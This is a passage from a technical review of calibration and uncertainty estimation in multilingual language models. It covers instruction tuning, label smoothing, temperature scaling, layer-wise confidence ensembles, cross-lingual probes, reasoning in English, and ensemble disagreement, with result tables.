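| Language | Accuracy before and after tuning (%) | ECE before tuning (points) | ECE after tuning | ECE after tuning with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
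| English | 46.1 → 52.9 | 3.2 | 31.1 | 4.5 |
| Swahili | 32.3 → 35.6 | 4.5 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| Yoruba | 27.6 → 29.6 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 6.5 |
| Amharic | 26.8 → 28.1 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Average of 42 languages | 32.6 → 37.2 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |

Confidence rose far more than accuracy in all four languages. ECE rose more in English than in Yoruba or Amharic, although Huang and colleagues emphasize the languages with little data, where accuracy improved least. Tuning thus seems to make models overconfident in general, and the effect spreads to languages outside the tuning data.

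The size of the effect also depends on the model and the tuning data. After tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, Llama's ECE in Yoruba rose from 5.2 to 5.4 points, and Mistral's fell slightly. After tuning on Alpaca, both rose above 11. On MMLU-ProX, tuning on two of the three datasets improved Mistral's average ECE from 15 points to about 13.

Label smoothing works by making the training targets less extreme. Normally, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct output and 0 for all others, so training keeps rewarding a larger difference between the logits. Smoothing mixes this target with equal probabilities for all K outputs:

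target = (1 − β) × original target + β / K

With four possible outputs and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct output and 0.025 for each of the others. The training loss is lowest when the correct output's logit exceeds each of the others by about 3.6. A larger difference increases the loss, so smoothing directly counteracts saturation.

Smoothing with β = 0.1 lowered the average ECE for every combination of model and dataset on both exams, rarely reduced accuracy, and needed no extra data in the languages tested. But even with smoothing, ECE on GlobalMMLU after tuning on Alpaca was 13 to 17 points, well above its level before tuning. Smoothing could also worsen calibration in individual languages. For Mistral tuned on Alpaca, it raised ECE in Amharic from 14 to 20 points, and a stronger setting raised it to 32. Gemma's low ECE in Yoruba and Amharic is also less impressive than it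 looks, because its accuracy there is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The examples used in tuning also affect how a model answers unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies examples that ask about things a model did not learn in its main training. As test questions became less familiar, the tuned models' answers increasingly resembled the answers in those examples. Depending on how tuning rewarded answers, models either guessed at random on unfamiliar questions or declined to answer. Tuning a model on confident answers to questions it can't answer may therefore teach it to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently too.

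### Does more data help?

An early study of data scarcity had a surprising result. In 2022, Ulmer and colleagues trained classifiers on different amounts of labelled text and tested whether their uncertainty was higher where they made larger errors. The tasks were:

- English: identifying what a user wants from a voice command, with 10,000 to 15,000 training examples. The unfamiliar test set contained commands outside the known categories.
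- Danish: finding names in text, with 1,000 to 4,000 sentences from news articles. The unfamiliar test set contained tweets.
- Finnish: labelling parts of speech, with 5,000 to 10,000 sentences. The unfamiliar text came from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

The study compared LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with BERT models, which are transformers. The LSTMs learned each task from scratch, while the BERT models had already been trained on large amounts of unlabelled text in the relevant language. Both types were tested in several versions that used different methods of estimating uncertainty.

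The main measure was Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of tokens by uncertainty with their ranking by the size of the model's error. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the best result for each model across several uncertainty measures. There are no English results because the English task gives each command a single label, so there are no errors on individual tokens to rank.

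| Model | Danish news | Danish tweets | Familiar Finnish | Unfamiliar Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU BERT | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Variational BERT | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

DDU BERT's uncertainty tracked its errors better than any other model's did on Danish news, but much worse than either LSTM's did on tweets. The LSTMs' uncertainty was about as good a guide to their errors on tweets as on news. On tweets, DDU BERT's uncertainty tracked its errors best when the model had trained on the fewest sentences, and more training data made it less reliable.

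BERT's uncertainty was nevertheless better for identifying tweets as unfamiliar input, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.50 for the single LSTM and 0.60 for the ensemble. It was generally higher on tweets but a poor guide to which words the model would get wrong. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that tuning makes BERT lose features that would have raised its uncertainty on those words, but they did not test this.

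The surprising pattern rests mainly on the Danish results, which come from a test set of only 109 tweets. The Finnish results are less dramatic, since DDU BERT remained the best of the four on unfamiliar text and the LSTMs also got worse. Results for whole sentences are hard to use because the paper's explanation of negative correlations contradicts its definition of the measure. All three languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and none of the tasks involved writing text.

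The study also varied only the labelled examples. Most differences between languages in today's models come from pretraining, where more text seems to help. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in languages with more web text. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme likewise found that a smaller training set made calibration only slightly worse in models that translate requests into programs. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that tuning can damage uncertainty estimates, but their study did not vary the number of examples. It remains unclear whether adding labelled data generally makes uncertainty estimates less useful on unfamiliar text.

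### Overconfidence or underconfidence?

The causes push confidence in different directions, and for tokenization the direction depends on how the score is calculated.

| Cause | Likely effect on unfamiliar input | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated softmax | Overconfidence | The proofs require unlimited inputs, which text can't provide |
| Drift towards the average prediction | Underconfidence if the labels are balanced and the model still gets many answers right | Mostly image classifiers |
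| Many tokens, multiplied probabilities | Underconfidence | The effect shrinks in larger models |
| Many tokens, length-normalized score | Overconfidence | Tests with output in English |
| Instruction tuning | Overconfidence | Small models and multiple-choice questions |
| More labelled data for a pretrained model | No clear direction, but possibly worse discrimination | Mainly one small Danish test |

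The type of answer can help narrow down the cause. On the exams where LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, its answer was a single letter in every language, so the way the answer was split into tokens can't be responsible, though the way the question was split may have made the task harder. When a model writes a long answer in a script that needs many tokens, a length-normalized score could be far too high even if the model's probabilities were low at the important steps. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the final layers of the network, which English text has shaped more than text in any other language, also contribute.

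## Can confidence be repaired with few labels in the new language?

The most direct way to repair a model's confidence scores in a new language is to collect its answers to questions in that language, have someone label each answer right or wrong, and fit the scores to those labels. Such labels are hard to get for languages with little text. Some methods need about 2,000 of them in the new language, and others need none.

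### Training an error detector in the language

With enough labels, a classifier can learn to recognize wrong answers from the model's hidden states. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were asked for the capitals, countries and official languages of various places, using about 2,500 questions of each kind, which GPT-4o-mini had translated from English. They also answered multiple-choice exam questions in every language except Urdu.

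For each task and language, Datta and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 2,000 of the model's answers and tested it on the remaining 500 or so. The network took the output of the model's last layer at the first token of the answer as its input. The table shows results for the questions about capitals, averaged over the four models.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
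| Model's accuracy (%) | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| AUROC, detector trained in the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, detector trained in English | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| AUROC, detector trained in all five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With training in the same language, detection was clearly more robust than accuracy on the factual questions, but hardly more robust on the exams. From English to Urdu, the model's accuracy fell by two-thirds, while the detector's advantage over chance fell by a third. The percentage drop in AUROC itself would understate the detector's loss, because chance is already 0.5. On the exam questions in Bengali, the detectors lost about half of their advantage over chance, and the models lost slightly more than half of their advantage over guessing.

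Some of the labels for the factual questions were also wrong. An automatic rule counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. When people checked 50 answers about capitals in each language, they agreed with the rule on 90% of the English answers but only 80 to 82% of the others. Most of the errors outside English were correct answers that the rule rejected because they were spelled differently. The models' real accuracy in the other languages is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the detectors were trained partly on wrong labels.

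Training one detector on all five languages worked nearly as well as training a separate one for each. The combined training set still had about 2,000 answers in each language, so this doesn't reduce the need for labels. Datta and colleagues reported the detectors' AUROC and accuracy but not their calibration, so the scores might still need correcting before they can be used as probabilities.

### Rescaling the confidence scores

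If a model's scores already rank its answers fairly well, they may only need rescaling, which takes fewer labels. Temperature scaling divides all the logits z by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The usual way to choose T is to minimize the average of −log p(correct answer) over a set of questions with known answers. This loss is large when the model gives the correct answer a very low probability. The most probable answer stays the same, because dividing the logits by T doesn't change which one is largest.

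One temperature can't calibrate a model in every language if the model is overconfident in some and underconfident in others. Suppose a question has two possible answers whose logits differ by 2, so the model's confidence is 0.88. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers confidence to 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles it and raises confidence to 0.98. If such answers are right 73% of the time in one language and 98% in another, the first language needs a temperature of 2 and the second needs 0.5. Using 2 for both would calibrate the first but widen the gap between confidence and accuracy in the second from 10 percentage points to 25.

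Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature to 15,000 labelled answers in the 15 languages of MMMLU. This temperature reduced the average ECE from 24.4 points to 15.4 for Aya, which is overconfident in all of the languages. For LLaMA3, which is well calibrated in English but underconfident in most of the other languages, ECE rose from 22.4 to 23.4. More labels would not have helped, because a shared temperature can't raise confidence in Japanese without also changing it in English.

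Fitting a separate temperature for each language would solve that problem, and it would take few labels because a temperature is a single number. But it would not fix calibration in every language. LLaMA3's average confidence in Swahili already matches its accuracy, yet the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

Isotonic regression can correct such errors because it can raise some scores and lower others. It replaces each confidence score with an accuracy estimated from labelled answers, never giving a higher score a lower estimate. For example, three equally large groups of answers might have confidence scores of 60%, 70% and 80% but accuracies of 50%, 40% and 70%. Because the second group is less accurate than the first, isotonic regression merges them and gives both a confidence of 45%. The third group gets 70%. This flexibility requires more labels,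 since each corrected confidence level is estimated separately and an estimate based on ten answers could be far off.

A single isotonic curve for all languages reduced Aya's ECE to 9.2 points but LLaMA3's only to 20.2. It didn't improve discrimination, because isotonic regression can create ties between scores but can't reverse their order. LLaMA3's AUROC was 0.64 before rescaling, 0.64 with the shared temperature and 0.63 with the isotonic curve.

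Translation can provide some of the labels. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning or calibrating a model with a small set of cheaply translated examples improved its calibration in languages other than English. A translated exam question keeps its answer key, so nobody has to mark the model's answers by hand. But mistranslated questions may distort the correction, as they distort tests of calibration.

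### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Rescaling can't add information that the scores lack, so Zhou and colleagues looked for better scores inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of LLaMA3, and normally computes logits only after the last one. They computed logits at every layer, as follows:

1. The model answers the question as usual, using its last layer.
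2. At each layer, the matrix that normally produces the final logits is applied to that layer's hidden state, and softmax converts the result into probabilities.
3. The probability that a layer gives to the model's final answer becomes that layer's confidence score.
4. Comparing these scores with whether the final answers are right gives an ECE for each layer.

The model's answer is the same throughout, and only the confidence attached to it changes.

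In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 onwards in LLaMA3, and then got worse. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer reduced LLaMA3's ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but slightly worsened it in English. The pattern also appeared in the other model families and in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

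Zhou and colleagues propose that the late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, while the last layers adapt it to mostly English output. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in how much of their training text is English.

Their method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses labelled answers to find, for each language, the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer, then averages the probabilities from those layers. A temperature or isotonic curve fitted for that language can then adjust the average. The table gives average results over the 15 languages of MMMLU, on questions not used for fitting.

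| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE (points) | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE (points) | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4 | 0.64 | 15.4 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one isotonic curve for all languages | 20.2 | 0.63 | 9.2 | 0.68 |
| Average of better layers, same layers for all languages | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
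| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE with a temperature for each language | 4.3 | 0.73 | 4.9 | 0.68 |
| LACE with an isotonic curve for each language | 3.1 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

For LLaMA3, most of the improvement comes from the choice of layers. Averaging the same set of better layers for every language roughly halves the ECE, and choosing the layers separately for each language halves it again. AUROC also rises from 0.64 to 0.73, which rescaling could not achieve. Adding isotonic regression gives the lowest ECE but loses some of the AUROC gain, so adding temperature scaling instead is probably better for deciding which answers to check.

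For Aya, the layers matter less. LACE without rescaling has a higher ECE than the last layer with a shared isotonic curve, and AUROC doesn't improve. Much of Aya's final result may come from having a separate curve for each language, but the table doesn't show whether it does, because the last layer was only tested with curves shared by all languages.

LACE used 1,000 labelled answers per language to select layers. Zhou and colleagues repeated the selection with fewer labels and measured its overlap with the original, dividing the number of layers in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.88 with 500 labels, 0.65 with 200 and 0.51 with 100. They conclude that about 500 labels are enough, but they compared only the selected layers, not the resulting calibration. With 100 labels the selection is likely to be noisy, because measured ECE is unreliable on so few answers.

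Labels from another task can partly replace labels from the target task. When Zhou and colleagues used Belebele's reading questions to choose layers for MMMLU's exam questions, LLaMA3's ECE fell from 22.2 to 15.6 points, about 40% of the improvement they got by choosing layers on exam questions. The method is also robust to mistakes in identifying the language. Giving 20% of the questions the wrong language label raised LLaMA3's ECE only from 6.0 to 6.3 points.

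LACE helped less when LLaMA3 had to write out its answers. Outside English, it reduced ECE from 38 to 19 points on school mathematics but only from 26 to 21 on open factual questions. In English, ECE rose from about 15 to 18 points on both tasks. A version that chose a layer for each question without knowing its language did as well as LACE on mathematics but worse on the factual questions. These tests used only 100 examples per language.

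### Borrowing labels from another language

If different languages share an internal signal of correctness, labels in one of them might be enough for all. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on French answers and applied it unchanged to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe computes

confidence = σ(v · Σₗ αₗhₗ + b)

where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, the weights αₗ add up to 1, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets v, b and the weights, so the probe can rely most on the layers that are most useful. The training data consisted of about 2,850 to 3,650 French answers that GPT-4.1 had marked right or wrong.

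Kyriakou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a set of trivia questions and a set of exam questions without the answer options. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on the trivia questions, using a probe that reads the hidden states at the last token of the answer. For comparison, it includes probes trained in each test language.

| Language of the question | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained in that language | ECE, French probe (points) | ECE, probe trained in that language |
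|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12 | 12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20 | 11 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22 | 13 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24 | 11 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 16 | 11 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 16 | 7 |

The French probe ranked Spanish answers as well as French ones but did much worse in Japanese. The Russian result doesn't fit a simple decline with distance from French. But when Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes in each of the six languages, ranking generally transferred best between related languages with the same script. On the exam questions, the differences were smaller, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 in all five new languages.

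Calibration followed a much less regular pattern. On the trivia questions, the French probe for Llama had an ECE of 11 points in Russian but 54 in Spanish, the closest relative of French in the test. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration transfers best when the model is about equally accurate in both languages, because a probe learns how often answers are right in its training data. This can't explain the Spanish result, since Llama answered 24% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 27% in French.

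The probes' training also affects their calibration. Right answers were rare, so Kyriakou and colleagues gave them extra weight in training. This tends to raise confidence above the true share of right answers, even in French. Rescaling the scores with a small number of labels might remove much of this error.

The length-normalized token probability of Qwen3's answers, which needs no labels, did about as well as the probe at ranking. On the same trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82 across all six languages, including 0.81 in Japanese. But its ECE was 54 to 62 points, so the probe's main advantage was better calibration.

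Another experiment suggests that different languages share an uncertainty signal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal features that indicate uncertainty when Qwen3-4B reads English stories. Adjusting the same features improved the model's accuracy on uncertain situations by about 7 points in Chinese stories and about 13 points in Italian stories. Like the languages in Kyriakou and colleagues' study, Chinese and Italian have plenty of training text, so these results don't show that the signal works in a low-resource language.

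### Why did detectors trained in English fail?

Datta and colleagues found that their English-trained detectors transferred poorly to low-resource languages. On questions about capitals, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, slightly above chance. Detectors trained in those languages reached 0.70 or 0.71.

Datta and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a single internal number for each answer. The number is around −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones in English, but around 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones in Urdu. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate in either language, but a rule learned in English would misjudge nearly every Urdu answer. In the actual experiment, the English pattern was mostly uninformative in Urdu rather than reversed, with an AUROC close to 0.5 rather than 0.

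A lack of training text can't fully explain why these detectors transferred worse than Kyriakou and colleagues' probes. German has plenty of text and is closely related to English, yet the English-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.62 on German, compared with 0.74 for one trained in German. English also isn't an especially poor source of labels, since Kyriakou and colleagues' probe had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80 in the other five languages when trained on English answers.

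The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. Datta and colleagues' detectors read only the last layer, while Kyriakou and colleagues' probe could use every layer. Removing the middle layers made that probe worse, and removing later layers sometimes improved its results in new languages. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the last layer is a poor source of confidence outside English. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training a middle-layer probe in English and applying it to Datta and colleagues' questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

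The loss from training in English also depended on the type of question. On the exam questions, the detectors trained in English did almost as well in Bengali as those trained in Bengali, with an average AUROC of about 0.62 against 0.64 in science subjects and 0.60 against 0.62 in the humanities. In Hindi, the loss was about 6 points in both subject groups. One possible reason is that the answer to an exam question starts with A, B, C or D in every language, while the name of a capital starts with a token in the language's own script. The last layer determines the next token, so a detector that reads this layer may depend heavily on that token. But this wouldn't explain the drop on capitals in German, which uses the same alphabet as English.

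When a language has no labels, checking whether repeated answers agree may be safer than using a detector trained in English. Datta and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training and compares the model's answer with 20 others sampled for the same question. On the questions about capitals, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.67 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the exam questions, it was only 0.53 or 0.54 in Hindi and Bengali.

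### Reasoning in English

Changing the prompt requires no labels in the new language and, unlike label smoothing, no retraining. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine uncertainty methods on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, using models that reasoned at length before answering. When the prompt told the models to reason in English about questions in a low-resource language, their uncertainty scores detected errors substantially better. This closed the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages.

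Methods based on token probabilities worked better for smaller models, while the model's own stated confidence worked better for larger ones.

Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models understand low-resource languages fairly well and that their weakness is generating text in them. The question was in the same language in both conditions, so a model that couldn't understand it should have gained little from reasoning in English.

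However, better error detection doesn't require good comprehension. Suppose a model misreads 40 of 100 Swahili questions and answers those wrongly, but gets the other 60 right. If its reasoning is less certain whenever it has misread a question, its confidence will still separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

Accuracy is a better test of comprehension, and it suggests instead that Qwen3-4B often fails to understand questions in Swahili. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the model scores 93% on questions in English, French and Swedish, but only 54% on questions in Swahili. It appears to do almost none of its reasoning in French or Swedish, and it also appears to reason in another language when the question is in Swahili. If the model writes hardly any Swahili, difficulty in writing it can't explain the gap, and poor comprehension is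 the more likely cause.

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) also finds that failures of understanding account for the largest share of the gap between languages. The study started a model's reasoning from the English meaning of the question, and the result held across several wordings of this opening.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) gives a more mixed picture, in which reasoning in English can create errors as well as prevent them. On school mathematics problems in low-resource languages, it attributes 77% of the wrong answers from English reasoning to translation mistakes, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. It counts only errors that the model would have avoided by reasoning in the language of the question. In those cases, the model could apparently understand the original question but lost part of its meaning when translating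 it into English.

Reasoning in English may improve confidence more through the reasoning itself than through better comprehension. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that making DeepSeek R1-32B reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore alternative answers. If models explore alternatives more effectively in English, their confidence could improve there even if they understand both languages equally well. Alfarano and colleagues' models reasoned at length in every condition, so length alone is unlikely to explain their result.

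The model could also have both weaknesses, with poor generation making its confidence less informative and poor comprehension making its answers less accurate. A test could separate them by giving the model a correct English translation of each question and having it reason in English as before. If error detection improved further, poor comprehension was part of the problem.

The main risk of reasoning in English is that a model may misread the question and then argue clearly and consistently for the wrong answer. Its confidence could then be high because nothing in the reasoning looks doubtful. A separate check for misunderstanding might catch some of these cases. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* tests classifiers trained to detect when a model has misunderstood a question. They generally detected misunderstanding better than the model's average confidence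 did, including for Qwen3-4B in languages the classifiers were not trained on.

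## Does disagreement between models reveal missing knowledge?

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that answer the same question. If one model misreads the input but stays confident, a different answer from another model might reveal the mistake.

### Total uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has S members, and member s gives answer y the probability pₛ(y). The ensemble's prediction is the average

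p̄(y) = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(y)

and the entropy of this average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. Writing out the average once inside the entropy formula gives

H(p̄) = −Σᵧ p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −(1/S) Σₛ Σᵧ pₛ(y) log p̄(y)

For each member, log p̄(y) equals log pₛ(y) minus log [pₛ(y) / p̄(y)]. Substituting this splits the total into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ) + (1/S) Σₛ KL(pₛ ‖ p̄)

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log (p/q) over all answers. It measures how far the distribution p is from q and is zero only if they are identical.

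The first part is the average entropy of the members, and the second is their disagreement. The disagreement is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much, on average, knowing which member was randomly chosen would reduce uncertainty about its answer. Researchers usually interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

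The table applies the formula to two models and a yes-or-no question, with entropy in bits.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If one model assigns an answer a probability of 99% and another assigns it 1%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had assigned 50%. Only the disagreement between the models distinguishes the two cases. When models contradict each other with near-certainty, at least one must be badly wrong, and more training data would probably help.

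When both models give 50%, the formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, which is correct for a coin toss. But two models that were not trained on Shan might also give 50% for a Shan question with a definite answer. That uncertainty is epistemic, because training on Shan text would remove it. Measuring disagreement doesn't detect it, although the total uncertainty is still high.

In the worst case, two models both assign 99% probability to "yes" when the answer is "no". Total uncertainty is low and disagreement is zero, so neither measure reveals the error. This can happen whenever the models' training data has the same gap. Two translation systems, or a hundred, that have only seen *canali* translated as "canals" will agree on "canals". Jiménez and colleagues' point about bias applies here, since disagreement captures only the errors that vary between models.

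### Ways to make an ensemble

The most direct method is a deep ensemble, in which developers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights, often with the training data in a different order. For a large language model, this means repeating the most expensive part of development, so most methods instead create variation within a single trained model.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. If it stays on at test time, repeated runs on the same question give slightly different predictions, as if they came from different networks.

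Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

(W₀ + BA)x

If W₀ has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and the narrow matrices have a width of 8, the add-on has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W₀. A LoRA ensemble consists of several such add-ons trained separately on the same model.

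Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a probability distribution over add-ons. The system draws several add-ons from it, runs the model with each and averages the predictions. The methods differ mainly in which numbers they make random. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every number in the matrix A. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small random matrix between B and A and uses a small network to set the matrix's distribution for each input. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random but controls each through a much smaller random matrix.

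Variation between these draws doesn't necessarily represent missing knowledge. Rahmati and colleagues describe the uncertainty captured by C-LoRA as aleatoric because the distribution depends on the input. They suggest also making other parts of the add-on random to capture epistemic uncertainty.

### Calibration on unfamiliar subjects

Rahmati and colleagues trained add-ons for Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on chemistry and physics questions far from the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in points, averaged over three runs. BLoB and C-LoRA each used ten draws.

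| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy / ECE | Chemistry accuracy / ECE | Physics accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 81.6 / 15.3 | 41.0 / 29.7 | 33.0 / 36.2 |
| Dropout | 81.5 / 14.3 | 39.0 / 28.7 | 31.0 / 36.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2 / 14.0 | 42.3 / 16.1 | 27.7 / 26.7 |
| BLoB | 81.4 / 3.8 | 44.0 / 12.6 | 33.7 / 17.6 |
| C-LoRA | 78.3 / 4.0 | 41.0 / 12.5 | 31.0 / 18.2 |

Dropout made almost no difference. The ensemble barely improved calibration on familiar questions but nearly halved the ECE in chemistry, as one would expect if its members disagree more on unfamiliar subjects. The two Bayesian methods had the lowest ECE everywhere, and neither was clearly better than the other.

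The chemistry and physics tests seem to have had only about 100 questions each. Such small tests inflate ECE, so the Bayesian methods' true calibration error in chemistry may be small. Physics is a less useful test because accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Much of the improvement came without combining different predictions. Rahmati and colleagues also tested BLoB and C-LoRA with a single adapter, using the mean of the learned distribution. In chemistry, this reduced ECE from 29.7 points to 14.1 and 15.4, and averaging predictions from ten draws lowered it by only another 2 or 3 points. In physics, averaging helped more, lowering ECE by 6 to 10 points.

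Lin and colleagues also started from OpenBookQA and Llama-2-7B, but tested four other fields.

| | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary LoRA (%) | 42.0 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| Accuracy, Bayesian-LoRA (%) | 46.3 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 50.6 |
| ECE, ordinary LoRA (points) | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| ECE, dropout | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
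| ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA had a much lower ECE than ordinary LoRA in all four fields. But temperature scaling achieved at least two-thirds of that reduction in three fields and a larger reduction in engineering.

The randomness itself seems to improve calibration. When Lin and colleagues reduced it almost to zero, ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 5.7 points to 9.8, the same as for ordinary LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA also had a lower ECE than the other methods they tried on mathematics problems with Qwen models of 14 and 30 billion parameters.

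Both papers measure the calibration of the averaged probabilities. Averaging can improve calibration just by making overconfident predictions less extreme, so these results don't show whether disagreement on a question indicates that the model lacks knowledge.

### How much missing knowledge is visible?

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested this more directly, using the models' log loss, the average of −log p(actual next token). Even a perfect model would have some loss, E, because text is never fully predictable, but any loss above E is reducible.

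For a calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the model doesn't use, which makes it a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but has a large reducible loss. Calibration seems a reasonable assumption for base models predicting single tokens, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public models and never reduced the loss by more than 0.34%.

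An ensemble divides its members' reducible loss into two parts:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first part is the loss that combining the members' predictions removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible because it comes from differences between the members. The second part is invisible because it remains after combining, and it includes every error that all members share.

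They combine the members by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The visible part then depends only on the predictions, so it can measure disagreement before the next token is known. In their experiments, it behaved much like mutual information.

The three pairs of models from the earlier example show how the split works. Suppose the question has a definite answer, so E is zero, and that answer is "yes" for the first two pairs and "no" for the third.

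| Probability of "yes" from each model | Average member loss (bits) | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% and 1% | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 99% and 99%, both wrong | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

The pair that shares a confident error has the largest loss, and none of it is visible.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 groups of public models, along with small models of their own that predict one byte at a time. Some groups, such as those from the Pythia and Delphi families, contained models that differed only in their random seed. Others paired related models, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. They tested the models on English web pages collected in August 2026.

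Disagreement fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the family. The invisible loss fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced disagreement by 17 to 37% and the invisible loss by 32 to 53%. In every family, the visible share of the reducible loss grew with size.

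The share of reducible loss visible as disagreement between models was still small, at about 9% for three Delphi models with 447 million parameters each and about 14% for three with 9.7 billion. Extending the trends to a trillion parameters gives 13 to 33%, depending on the model family. The highest figure is for pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, perhaps because the two generations differ in their training data as well as their random seeds.

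These shares depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it from how loss falls with model size. Their conclusion held across the range of values they considered plausible. If E were zero, however, the visible share would shrink with size in all four public model families they checked. The decline in disagreement doesn't depend on E.

### Does it identify the right places?

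Even if disagreement reveals only a small share of a model's missing knowledge, it could be useful if it is highest where the model knows least. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions as a substitute for the true probabilities and measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from them at each position in a text. They then tried to predict this distance from disagreement, from one model's entropy, and from a probe on one model's hidden states.

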